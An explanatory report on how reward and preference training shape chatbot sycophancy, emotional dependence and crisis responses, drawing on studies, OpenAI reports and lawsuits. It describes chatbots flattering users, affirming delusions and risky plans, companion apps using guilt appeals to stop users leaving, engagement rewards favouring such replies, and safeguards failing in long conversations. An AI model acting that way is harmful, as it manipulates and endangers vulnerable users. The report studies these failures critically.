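The data can still be unsafe to train on even though the overall preference is weak. In the worked example, a 55-to-45 preference raised the probability of a reply from 10% to 45%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also note that a preference model might learn to reward agreement from cases where it is appropriate, then reward it in cases where it isn't.

An LLM judge can introduce the same bias towards sycophancy as human raters. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus to write scoring criteria for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that challenged the user's position. For each of 20 values, the researchers then used GRPO to train a small Llama model twice, once with criteria that favoured the value and once with criteria that favoured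 its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the models trained towards the values and 36.9% in those trained towards their opposites.

The three-point difference is modest, and the researchers had picked those 20 values because they expected them to cause problems. Randomly chosen values had mixed effects. Still, supportiveness, which any therapy team would want, produced the largest gap, at six points.

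Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message had a bigger effect, without any further training. It raised inappropriate agreement by seven points on average across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. In 2025, OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The profiles in this experiment were synthetic, so the seven-point increase measures the models' sensitivity to user information and may not match the effect in a real app, which may store only incomplete information about its users.

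### Validating a feeling, endorsing a plan

Some people object that what researchers call sycophancy is what good therapists do. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana found this argument on Reddit's ChatGPT forum (*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, 2026). One user cited Carl Rogers, the psychologist who considered unconditional positive regard essential to therapy. Another, who claimed to work in mental wellness, praised GPT-4o for telling people that seeking support took courage. Others said that GPT-4o's validation had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis, and some credited it with saving their lives.

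The objection holds for feelings. Suppose a user writes, "My manager gave my presentation to Daniel. She's getting ready to fire me, so I'm resigning tonight before she can." A chatbot could reply, "You put weeks into that. No wonder you're hurt and worried about your job." This validates the user's feelings, which are real whatever the manager intends. Adding "It does sound as though she's pushing you out" would endorse a belief that the user has supported with one piece of evidence. Adding "Leaving on your own terms would be powerful" would endorse a plan that could leave the user without an income.

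A therapist could say the first of these sentences, then ask what else might explain the manager's decision and whether the resignation could wait a few days. Rogers's idea is about accepting the person, and a therapist can accept someone completely without agreeing with them about their manager. Telling people that it took courage to ask for help is also validation, and it is usually accurate.

Cheng and colleagues' first experiment supports the distinction. They varied the warmth of a reply separately from whether it affirmed the user's behaviour. Affirmation changed how people judged themselves and whether they wanted to make amends, while a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on either. A chatbot can therefore be both warm and candid, although Ibrahim and colleagues found that training for warmth can increase agreement with false beliefs.

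Raters could help a preference model distinguish warmth from endorsement by comparing two equally warm replies, only one of which endorses the user's belief or plan. Without such comparisons, the model may reward endorsement along with warmth, or a crude penalty may teach it to penalize both.

Withholding agreement can do harm too. Someone who describes being hit and asks whether it counts as abuse needs to hear that it does. It would be cruel for a chatbot to respond to every such disclosure by asking for the other side of the story. This is why Bhattacharjee and colleagues define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement.

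The Reddit discussions are weak evidence about benefits. Noshin and colleagues collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025, after the rollback. Using word lists, they estimated that about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy and 9.5% was negative. Users may also say they feel better when their condition has not improved.

Some of the critics were users with mental health problems. One, who had health anxiety, said that ChatGPT supplied illness statistics when asked and left them stuck in the cycle of worry. Another described people who drift away from friends because the chatbot keeps telling them that they are right. Noshin and colleagues conclude that sycophancy may have therapeutic uses under professional supervision and that trying to remove it entirely may be a mistake. The supporters' examples are mostly arguments for validation, which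 a chatbot can offer without endorsing everything a person believes.

### What became of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew the April version after a few days, but many people remained attached to the earlier version it restored. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying subscribers after they protested. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model's style as complacent and people-pleasing. According to OpenAI (2026), some subscribers said they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and needed time to move their work to a newer model. The company says their feedback shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

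InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект починає сперечатися з людьми* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o gave sycophantic replies 14.5% of the time and GPT-5 less than 6%. OpenAI had withdrawn the April version months before GPT-5 came out, so the 14.5% probably describes the milder version that replaced it.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. Business customers could use it in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software developers could still use it, but in October OpenAI was preparing to withdraw the oldest version available to them.

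The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that a campaign to save the model was still active that month. One campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so that people could keep running it themselves. OpenAI would not be able to monitor those copies or roll them back.

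## Dependence: a companion app rewarded for engagement, and trials of heavy use

Developers can train a chatbot on users' behaviour as well as their thumbs ratings. They can record whether someone keeps typing after a reply or comes back the next day without asking for a rating. Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggested that flattery can bring people back, but guilt, romance or habit can too. Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, published an early and unusually open account of training on such behaviour.

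### How Chai turned continued conversation into a reward

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, wanted to avoid paying people to rank replies. Their simplest label came from the chat logs. A reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message after it, and as unengaging if it was the last one before the user stopped. A second kind of label recorded whether the user had pressed the button to request a different reply.

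They trained a small language model to predict these labels from the recent conversation. Its score is the estimated probability that the user will continue, so training it doesn't require pairs of replies or the Bradley-Terry formula.

Suppose a user writes, "I feel better now, I'm off to meet my sister." The chatbot answers, "Have a lovely time," and the user leaves. That reply counts as a failure in the training data, whereas "Wait, can I tell you something first?" would probably have counted as a success.

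Chai's chatbot, a six-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels, generated four candidate replies to each message, and the app showed the user the one that a reward model scored highest. In live A/B tests, selecting replies this way lengthened the average conversation by up to 70%. A separate 30-day test compared three reward models with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
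|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least, so conversation length and retention are partly separate outcomes. Irvine and colleagues did not measure loneliness, dependence or wellbeing in any of these tests.

### Why PPO would push the same way

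Irvine and colleagues used the reward model to select replies instead of training the chatbot with PPO, so the chatbot's parameters never changed. They called the method a first step towards PPO. Both methods favour the replies the reward model scores highest, but with selection, picking one reply from four can make any particular reply at most four times as common.

Suppose the chatbot answers goodbyes with a guilt-laden plea to stay 2% of the time. The reward model gives the plea a 0.9 chance of keeping the user and every other reply 0.6. If the chatbot generates four candidate replies to each goodbye, at least one is a plea 7.8% of the time, so the user sees a plea at most that often. Under the formula for the ideal KL-penalised policy, with β at 0.1, the plea would appear 29% of the time.

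Some evidence suggests which replies a reward for engagement would favor. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation, such as guilt appeals, when users said goodbye. These tactics increased engagement. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that expressed needs of their own, including one that constantly asked for reassurance that its user loved it.

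In the chat logs studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations lasted more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. A reward model trained to predict whether users will keep chatting could learn to reward romance from this correlation, even if romance didn't cause the extra length.

Meta has since used reinforcement learning to make its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger more engaging. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) based the reward mainly on which reply paid annotators chose as more engaging. To help select examples for supervised fine-tuning, they predicted whether the user would continue within ten minutes. In week-long A/B tests, seven of eight new versions increased engagement, and the largest rise in engagement per active user was 19.4%. Switching from an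 online form of DPO to GRPO also helped.

One version was over-optimised. The reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, yet engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team then aimed to keep that win rate below 65%. This limit protects engagement, but the team did not track dependence among its metrics, which included emoji use and preachy tone.

The choice of reward signal also matters. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes chatbots rewarded for predicted "love" reactions. The most aggressively trained one received 28% more of these reactions, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It also began to end conversations unnecessarily, which Chai's label would discourage.

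### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Whether engagement is a dangerous target depends partly on what heavy use does to people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal, or anything the participant liked).

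Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The dependence scale covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Problematic use means excessive or compulsive use that harms other parts of life.

Because the researchers assigned the conditions at random, differences between the groups can show cause and effect. The clearest difference was in daily use, which averaged 6.2 minutes with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 by text. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics.

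Adjusting for talking time weakens these comparisons. If an expressive voice makes people dependent by keeping them talking, the adjustment removes that effect.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent and with more problematic use, and they socialised less, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. This is a correlation, since participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in week two, for example, might have become lonelier and talked more as a result. Few people used the chatbot heavily. The average was 5.3 minutes a day and the highest was 28.

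The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month, and the season could explain either change. The first dependence score came after a week of use, so the baseline included any dependence that had formed by then.

Longer studies find similar correlations. Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year, and 404 Media reports that higher chatbot use was associated with greater loneliness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower wellbeing through reduced contact with people.

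### Randomising how hard the chatbot tries to bond

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's manner instead. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. Kirk's team scaled one up or down to make five versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They ranged from the coldest, which was formal and impersonal, to the warmest, which joked, simulated emotions, claimed lived experience and showed interest in a relationship with the user.

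The team recruited 2,028 adults in the UK and had them talk with a randomly assigned version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether it remembered earlier conversations. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.

| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking |
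|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

People therefore became more attached without becoming measurably better or worse off. The 95% confidence interval for emotional health was −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a very small average effect over four weeks.

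The appeal of relationship-seeking chatbots also faded, with participants rating them 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session but only four points more by the twentieth. Preference data from single conversations would have captured the initial lead but not the decline. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overstate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run.

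They also looked for people who became sadder about separation from the chatbot while coming to like it less, a pattern they treat as a sign of dependency. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. They would expect one additional case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one for every 11 when relationship-seeking was combined with emotional topics.

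This classification relies on a single question about sadness and is far from a diagnosis. Sadness also rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it, but relationship-seeking made no significant difference to that percentage overall.

Attachment peaked with a moderately warm chatbot and was lower with the warmest. That drop is not reassuring, because the typical model released in 2025 scored fairly close to the level of warmth at which attachment peaked.

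After the month, people who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with a separate group of 1,506 people who had used the chatbot only once suggests that the personal conversations were unhelpful rather than harmful, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to that group. The chatbot also had no training in therapy.

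### Do lonely people benefit?

AI companions seem to relieve loneliness in the short term. In a week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants' loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before a daily chat and were about 7.6 points lower after it. Loneliness also declined gradually over the week, but it did in the control group too, perhaps because the daily check-ins themselves made participants feel cared for.

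Relief after a conversation may not last. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a randomised study of 296 new students at the University of British Columbia. For two weeks, each texted a student they didn't know, chatted with a supportive chatbot, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot improved mood more than journaling did, but had no greater effect on loneliness.

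The researchers point out that students have many chances to meet people, and that a companion might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone. Trials of healthy or sociable volunteers can't show whether it would.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025) also found no overall harm or benefit in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 people to use the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups, though a study of this size could easily miss a small effect. Four weeks after the study ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

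These trials are evidence that a few minutes a day with a companion app does not make most people dependent. They provide much less evidence about people who seek one out, use it for hours and tell it things they tell nobody else.

### What an engagement reward favours

Two invented users, Nina and Owen, started using a chatbot during a period of low mood. Nina talks to it every evening for 90 days and has begun cancelling other plans to make time for it. Owen talks to it 12 times in three weeks, tries some of its suggestions, rejoins his football team and stops using it. Chai's simplest label counts every reply except the last in each session as engaging.

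| | Nina | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 90 | 12 |
| Replies per session | 20 | 10 |
| Replies labelled engaging | 1,710 of 1,800 | 108 of 120 |
| Active on day 30 | Yes | No |

Replies to Nina earn the better label 95% of the time, and replies to Owen 90%. Nina also supplies 15 times as many training examples, so the reward model mostly learns what keeps people like her talking. A retention test counts Owen's leaving after he recovers the same as if he had deleted the app because he hated it.

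Replacing the label with an expert's judgement of each reply would help, but not enough. A single exchange rarely shows the pattern of use, and even an expert who knows Nina's history can only guess how a reply will affect her habits, because the expert must judge it before seeing its effects. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to improve wellbeing, makes the related point that labels from single sessions favour quick emotional relief and smooth conversation over results that take longer to appear.

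### Rewards over longer periods

PPO doesn't require an episode to end after one reply, so a developer could treat a month of conversations as one episode and reward the policy at the end of it. But a longer episode doesn't help if the reward is still engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest rewarded recommendations for what users did later and judged the results by engagement and return visits. By those measures, Nina would count as an even greater success after three months than after one.

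A mental-health chatbot called Ash provides a more relevant test. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used AI agents to study its conversations and propose changes to its system prompt, without retraining the model. They tested each set of proposals on users for about 48 hours and usually adopted the proposal with the highest next-day retention. After eight rounds, retention had risen by an estimated 13.2%. Multiplying the gains measured in each round would have given 29.4%, which is too high because picking the winner of a noisy test exaggerates its effect.

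The team defends retention as a stand-in for benefit. Retention can be measured without questionnaires, people have to come back before anyone can measure a longer-term effect, and Ash users who engage more tend to show greater improvement in depression scores. This last finding is a correlation, and people may well stay because they are improving. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the results they ultimately care about take too long to measure for each change.

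The team had clinicians review every proposed prompt before users saw it, and ruled out any version that did worse on safety or sycophancy. One prompt that asked for shorter replies had acceptable retention, but the team rejected it because 13.78% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.72% for the existing prompt. Retention and candour did not always conflict, as a version called "Honest over agreeable" produced one of the largest gains in retention.

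The safeguards did not include a check for dependence. The final prompt also tells Ash never to take a conversation emotionally deeper than the user has. Users may appreciate that, but therapists sometimes have to raise a subject that a patient avoids, and a reward for next-day retention could penalise a chatbot for doing so.

Measuring dependence directly is harder than counting visits. Continued use is a poor measure on its own, because the students in the UBC study who were most likely to keep going afterwards were those texting another person. Researchers can use questionnaires to ask about distress, failed attempts to cut down and time with other people. Conversations also contain clues. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which classifies risks in conversations with AI companions, quotes a user who was sad to be venting to an AI because there seemed to be no one else. A program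 could flag such messages, but the most dependent users may never write one.

These measures would also be hard to use as a reward. If Nina's dependence score rises after a month, PPO has one number for about 600 replies and no easy way to determine which of them contributed. Simulated users would make data cheaper, but Williams and colleagues found training unstable at only ten turns, and nobody knows whether a language model can realistically imitate a month of growing attachment. No published experiment appears to have trained a chatbot on dependence or wellbeing measured weeks later.

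A slow measure may be more useful as a condition for release. An 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.05 standard deviations in wellbeing, at the 5% significance level, requires about 6,300 people in each group. A large app could recruit that many, but one group would have to keep the old version for weeks as a comparison. Ash has no such long-term group because its developers' policy forbids leaving users on a prompt that the developers strongly believe is worse. They judge which prompt is worse mainly by next-day retention.

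## Crisis disclosures in ChatGPT: failures, retraining and lawsuits

Someone who discloses a plan to die may need a good answer within minutes, while dependence can take months to develop. Much of the public evidence about how widely used chatbots handle these disclosures concerns ChatGPT, and it comes mainly from OpenAI's reports and from families suing the company.

### Missed hints and affirmed delusions

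In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) wrote short messages showing signs of suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder. They compared the replies of several language models with those of 16 therapists. The therapists replied appropriately 93% of the time, and the models less than 80%.

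In one message, a person who had just lost their job asked a factual question whose answer could have helped with a suicide plan. Some models expressed sympathy about the job and then answered the question. In another message, a person was convinced they were dead and wondered why everyone treated them normally. Models often failed to say that the person was alive, and Moore and colleagues thought this was probably due to sycophancy. Larger and newer models had the same problems.

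Ordinary preference training could easily produce the first of these errors, because a rater who takes the question literally would have no reason to rate the reply poorly.

The study used only a handful of scripted messages and judged one reply to each, so it could not show what happens when a person returns to the subject over hundreds of messages.

### The admission of August 2025

Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and drew him deeper into hopelessness, whereas a trusted person would have urged him to get professional help (Los Angeles Times, 2025). According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they also allege that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or flagged them for human review. They say it used such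 technology to block requests for copyrighted material but did not apply it to conversations about self-harm.

OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the family's lawyer called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

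On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post about people who use ChatGPT in a crisis. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting better at knowing when you need real human support* quotes the post's main admission, that ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages "might eventually offer an answer that goes against our safeguards". OpenAI also said that its classifier, which looks for dangerous content, sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and failed to block a reply.

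One likely reason is that most preference training uses short exchanges. A language model also bases each reply on the conversation so far, so hundreds of intimate or compliant messages can make another such message more likely.

Long conversations would fail more often even if the safeguards never weakened. If each reply has a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, a conversation with 200 replies has a 63% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply.

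### The October 2025 retraining

In early September OpenAI announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025)). On 3 October it deployed a retrained default model, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

OpenAI published the results later that month in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company had written detailed guides describing sensitive conversations and desirable replies. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped by writing ideal replies, rating the models' replies or giving advice. OpenAI then trained the model further but did not name the algorithm, so the results are not evidence for PPO or any other particular method.

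OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

| Area | Weekly users affected | Replies that met OpenAI's guides, before and after | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
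| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 0.07% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

An automated grader produced the before-and-after figures by comparing the new GPT-5 with the previous version on more than 1,000 conversations in each area. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9% failure rate for suicide and self-harm does not apply to ordinary use. OpenAI estimated that, in real traffic, replies falling short of its guides had become 65% less common in the first two areas and about 80% less common in the third.

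The clinicians' judgements are better evidence than the automated grades because OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to grade it automatically, and a model can learn to follow a written guide more thoroughly than it satisfies clinicians. In the automated test, failures on psychosis and mania fell by 89%, while clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies. The two figures are not directly comparable because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o.

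Clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If they had approved 70% of replies, 74% agreement would be about 0.38 after correcting for chance. This is better than the agreement among Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists, who had a harder task.

OpenAI also tested long conversations it selected as likely to make its models fail, and estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in them. This addresses the weakness it admitted in August.

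One of OpenAI's published examples shows what such a guide can miss. A frightened user writes that aircraft are targeting them, stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The retrained model replies gently that no aircraft can do that, suggests ways to calm down, and recommends talking to a professional or someone they trust. This is much better than affirming the delusion, but the reply leaves out two questions a clinician would want answered: whether the user feels in danger of hurting themselves or anyone else, and whether somebody is with them.

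OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. The tests had covered neither when the company released the sycophantic GPT-4o update six months earlier.

### Why an average reward neglects crises

An average reward can hide crises in the same way as the average cost in *Safe RLHF*. Suppose that a change in training makes a chatbot more soothing. The reward rises by 0.1 in the 98% of conversations that involve no crisis, and falls by 3 in the other 2%, where the chatbot now reassures people instead of asking about danger. The average change is

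0.98 × 0.1 − 0.02 × 3 = 0.098 − 0.06 = 0.038.

The change raises the average reward, so training reinforces it, even though the loss in each crisis is 30 times the gain in each ordinary conversation. The change would lower the average only if crises made up more than 3.2% of conversations. If they made up 0.05%, the share OpenAI found for messages, the loss in each crisis would have to be about 200 points to cancel a gain of 0.1 in every other conversation.

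PPO compares each reply with the reward expected for that particular message, but this does not by itself prevent the problem. A policy can learn separate behaviour for crises, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did for susceptible users, but only if it recognises the crisis, the reward favours the right reply, and the training data contain enough examples. A random sample of 31,000 messages, the number of prompts in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, would contain about 16 with signs of suicidal thoughts, and many of those signs would be indirect. With so few examples, a style learned from thousands of ordinary messages is likely to spread to crises too.

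Developers can add more crisis conversations to the training data. If these made up 10% of the data in the example above, the same change would lower the average reward by 0.21, so the chatbot would not learn it. This works only if the better reply to a crisis gets the higher reward. It also makes the chatbot more likely to respond to other conversations as if they were crises.

### Safeguards outside the reward

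A developer can also handle crises with separate systems that preference training does not change. One is a classifier that estimates the probability that a message or conversation contains a crisis disclosure and triggers an action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Training the chatbot to be warmer does not alter the classifier, so a failure in the chatbot's responses need not cause a failure in crisis detection.

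A classifier that reads each message separately will miss a risk that emerges gradually. Someone might mention losing a job on Monday, giving away a dog on Wednesday and feeling strangely calm on Friday. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries to help ChatGPT recognise this kind of risk. In OpenAI's internal tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, the summaries increased safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. A 39% relative rise would bring the rate of safe responses to 83% if it started at 60%, but to only 42% if it started at 30%.

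The second safeguard is routing, which sends a flagged message to a model better trained to handle it. OpenAI began testing this in September 2025. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the system chooses a model for each message and that any switch is temporary. A person who discloses a suicidal thought and then changes the subject may therefore return to the ordinary model while still in danger.

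Scripted resources are fixed messages written in advance, usually with a crisis line number. They remain available 300 messages into a conversation, and a user cannot persuade the chatbot to change them. Some laws now require crisis protocols that include them. However, everyone receives the same text, whether they have just mentioned suicide for the first time or have already called the number and found it unhelpful.

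The last safeguard is to alert another person. OpenAI's parental controls can alert parents if ChatGPT detects that their teenager may be in distress. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar option for adults, who can nominate a friend, relative or caregiver. OpenAI may notify that person if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern. The user must have nominated someone beforehand, which an isolated person may be unable or unwilling to do.

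Detecting a crisis does little good if nobody acts on it. Michigan Public (2026) reports on seven lawsuits by families of people injured or killed in a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026. The families allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence but did not tell the authorities. That case involved danger to other people, but developers must also decide who reviews a flagged suicide disclosure, how quickly, and what the reviewer is allowed to do.

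### Most flags are false alarms

Most of the people flagged by even an accurate classifier will not be in crisis, because crises are rare. Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else whom it does not flag. The table is based on a million weekly users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are at risk. It compares a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity to a stricter setting with 70% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity.

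| | Lower threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk who are flagged | 1,350 | 1,050 |
| People at risk who are missed | 150 | 450 |
| Other people who are flagged | 9,985 | 999 |
| Share of flagged people who are at risk | 12% | 51% |

With the lower threshold, 88% of the people flagged are not at risk. The stricter threshold removes most of these false alarms but misses three times as many people at risk. OpenAI acknowledges the same difficulty and compares it to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

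False alarms also distort estimates of how common crises are. Counting every flag at the lower threshold would put the share of users at risk at 1.13%, more than seven times the true figure in this example. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its own estimates considerably.

Human reviewers could check the flags, but they would have to review 11,335 per million users each week, or about 5.7 million a week at the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025. A second automated check would reduce the number. If it had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and its errors were independent of the first classifier's, 55% of the people still flagged would be at risk, but it would miss another 135 at-risk people per million users. In practice it would probably miss more, because an indirect disclosure that is hard for one classifier to detect is likely to be hard for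 another.

How certain a developer needs to be that a user is at risk depends on the action. When a flag is right 12% of the time, acting on it is worthwhile if the benefit to a person at risk is more than about seven times the harm to a person who is not. A direct, kind question about suicide easily meets that test, since someone who is only tired can answer no. But telling a parent or the police could expose a teenager to an abusive father or bring armed officers to a frightened person's home, so a trained person should review the case first if there is time.

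### The costs of over-reaction

A cautious classifier might flag a novelist working on a death scene, a widow describing her husband's suicide, and a man who has had passing suicidal thoughts for years and discusses them with his therapist. If the chatbot refuses to continue, the novelist is merely annoyed, but the widow may feel that she has said something shameful. The man may learn not to mention those thoughts again, which would leave the chatbot and the classifier little to detect if he later forms a plan.

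Repeating a hotline number can have the same effect. A person who receives the number every time they mention feeling hopeless may come to see it as a way to end the conversation. Repetition may also not be enough, because if ChatGPT did direct Adam to help more than 100 times, as OpenAI says in its defence in the Raine case, those messages did not keep him safe. A clinician who had given a patient a number once would ask whether they had called it, what happened, and who could be with them that night.

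People disagree about whether a chatbot should end the conversation when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT neither stopped talking with him nor alerted emergency services when he did so. Stopping can prevent a long exchange from becoming more dangerous, but it can also leave someone alone at the worst moment. A better default is for the chatbot to refuse to give harmful information but keep talking, ask about immediate danger and help the person reach somebody. This depends on the chatbot still refusing after hundreds of messages, and OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that ChatGPT might not.

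Users dislike some of these precautions. Turley announced the routing tests after what he called "strong reactions" to GPT-4o's responses. But OpenAI found that users in everyday chats had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without safety summaries. That is encouraging, but no classifier would flag most everyday chats, so a better test would use people like the widow and the novelist.

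Training can make over-reaction worse if the reward depends only on whether a reply mentions a crisis line. A developer therefore needs test conversations that sound alarming but involve no danger, and should report the false alarm rate alongside the share of crises the chatbot handles well.

### Lawsuits and rulings

In November 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits in California for six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The lawyers allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, Fortune (2025) reported. A month later, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions and directed them at her before he killed her and himself, according to Fortune (2025). In a later suit described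 in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

The courts' reported decisions have been procedural:

- In February 2026 a California judge ruled on a petition to coordinate the state cases, which now proceed together as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).
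- In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit by the estate of Adams's son. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the overlap with the state litigation was not enough to justify waiting.
- In August Judge Ethan Schulman, who oversees the coordinated cases, approved a team of lawyers to lead them for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

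None of these decisions determines whether ChatGPT was defective or caused a death.

State governments have since sued OpenAI too. Florida sued in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits with large identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency.

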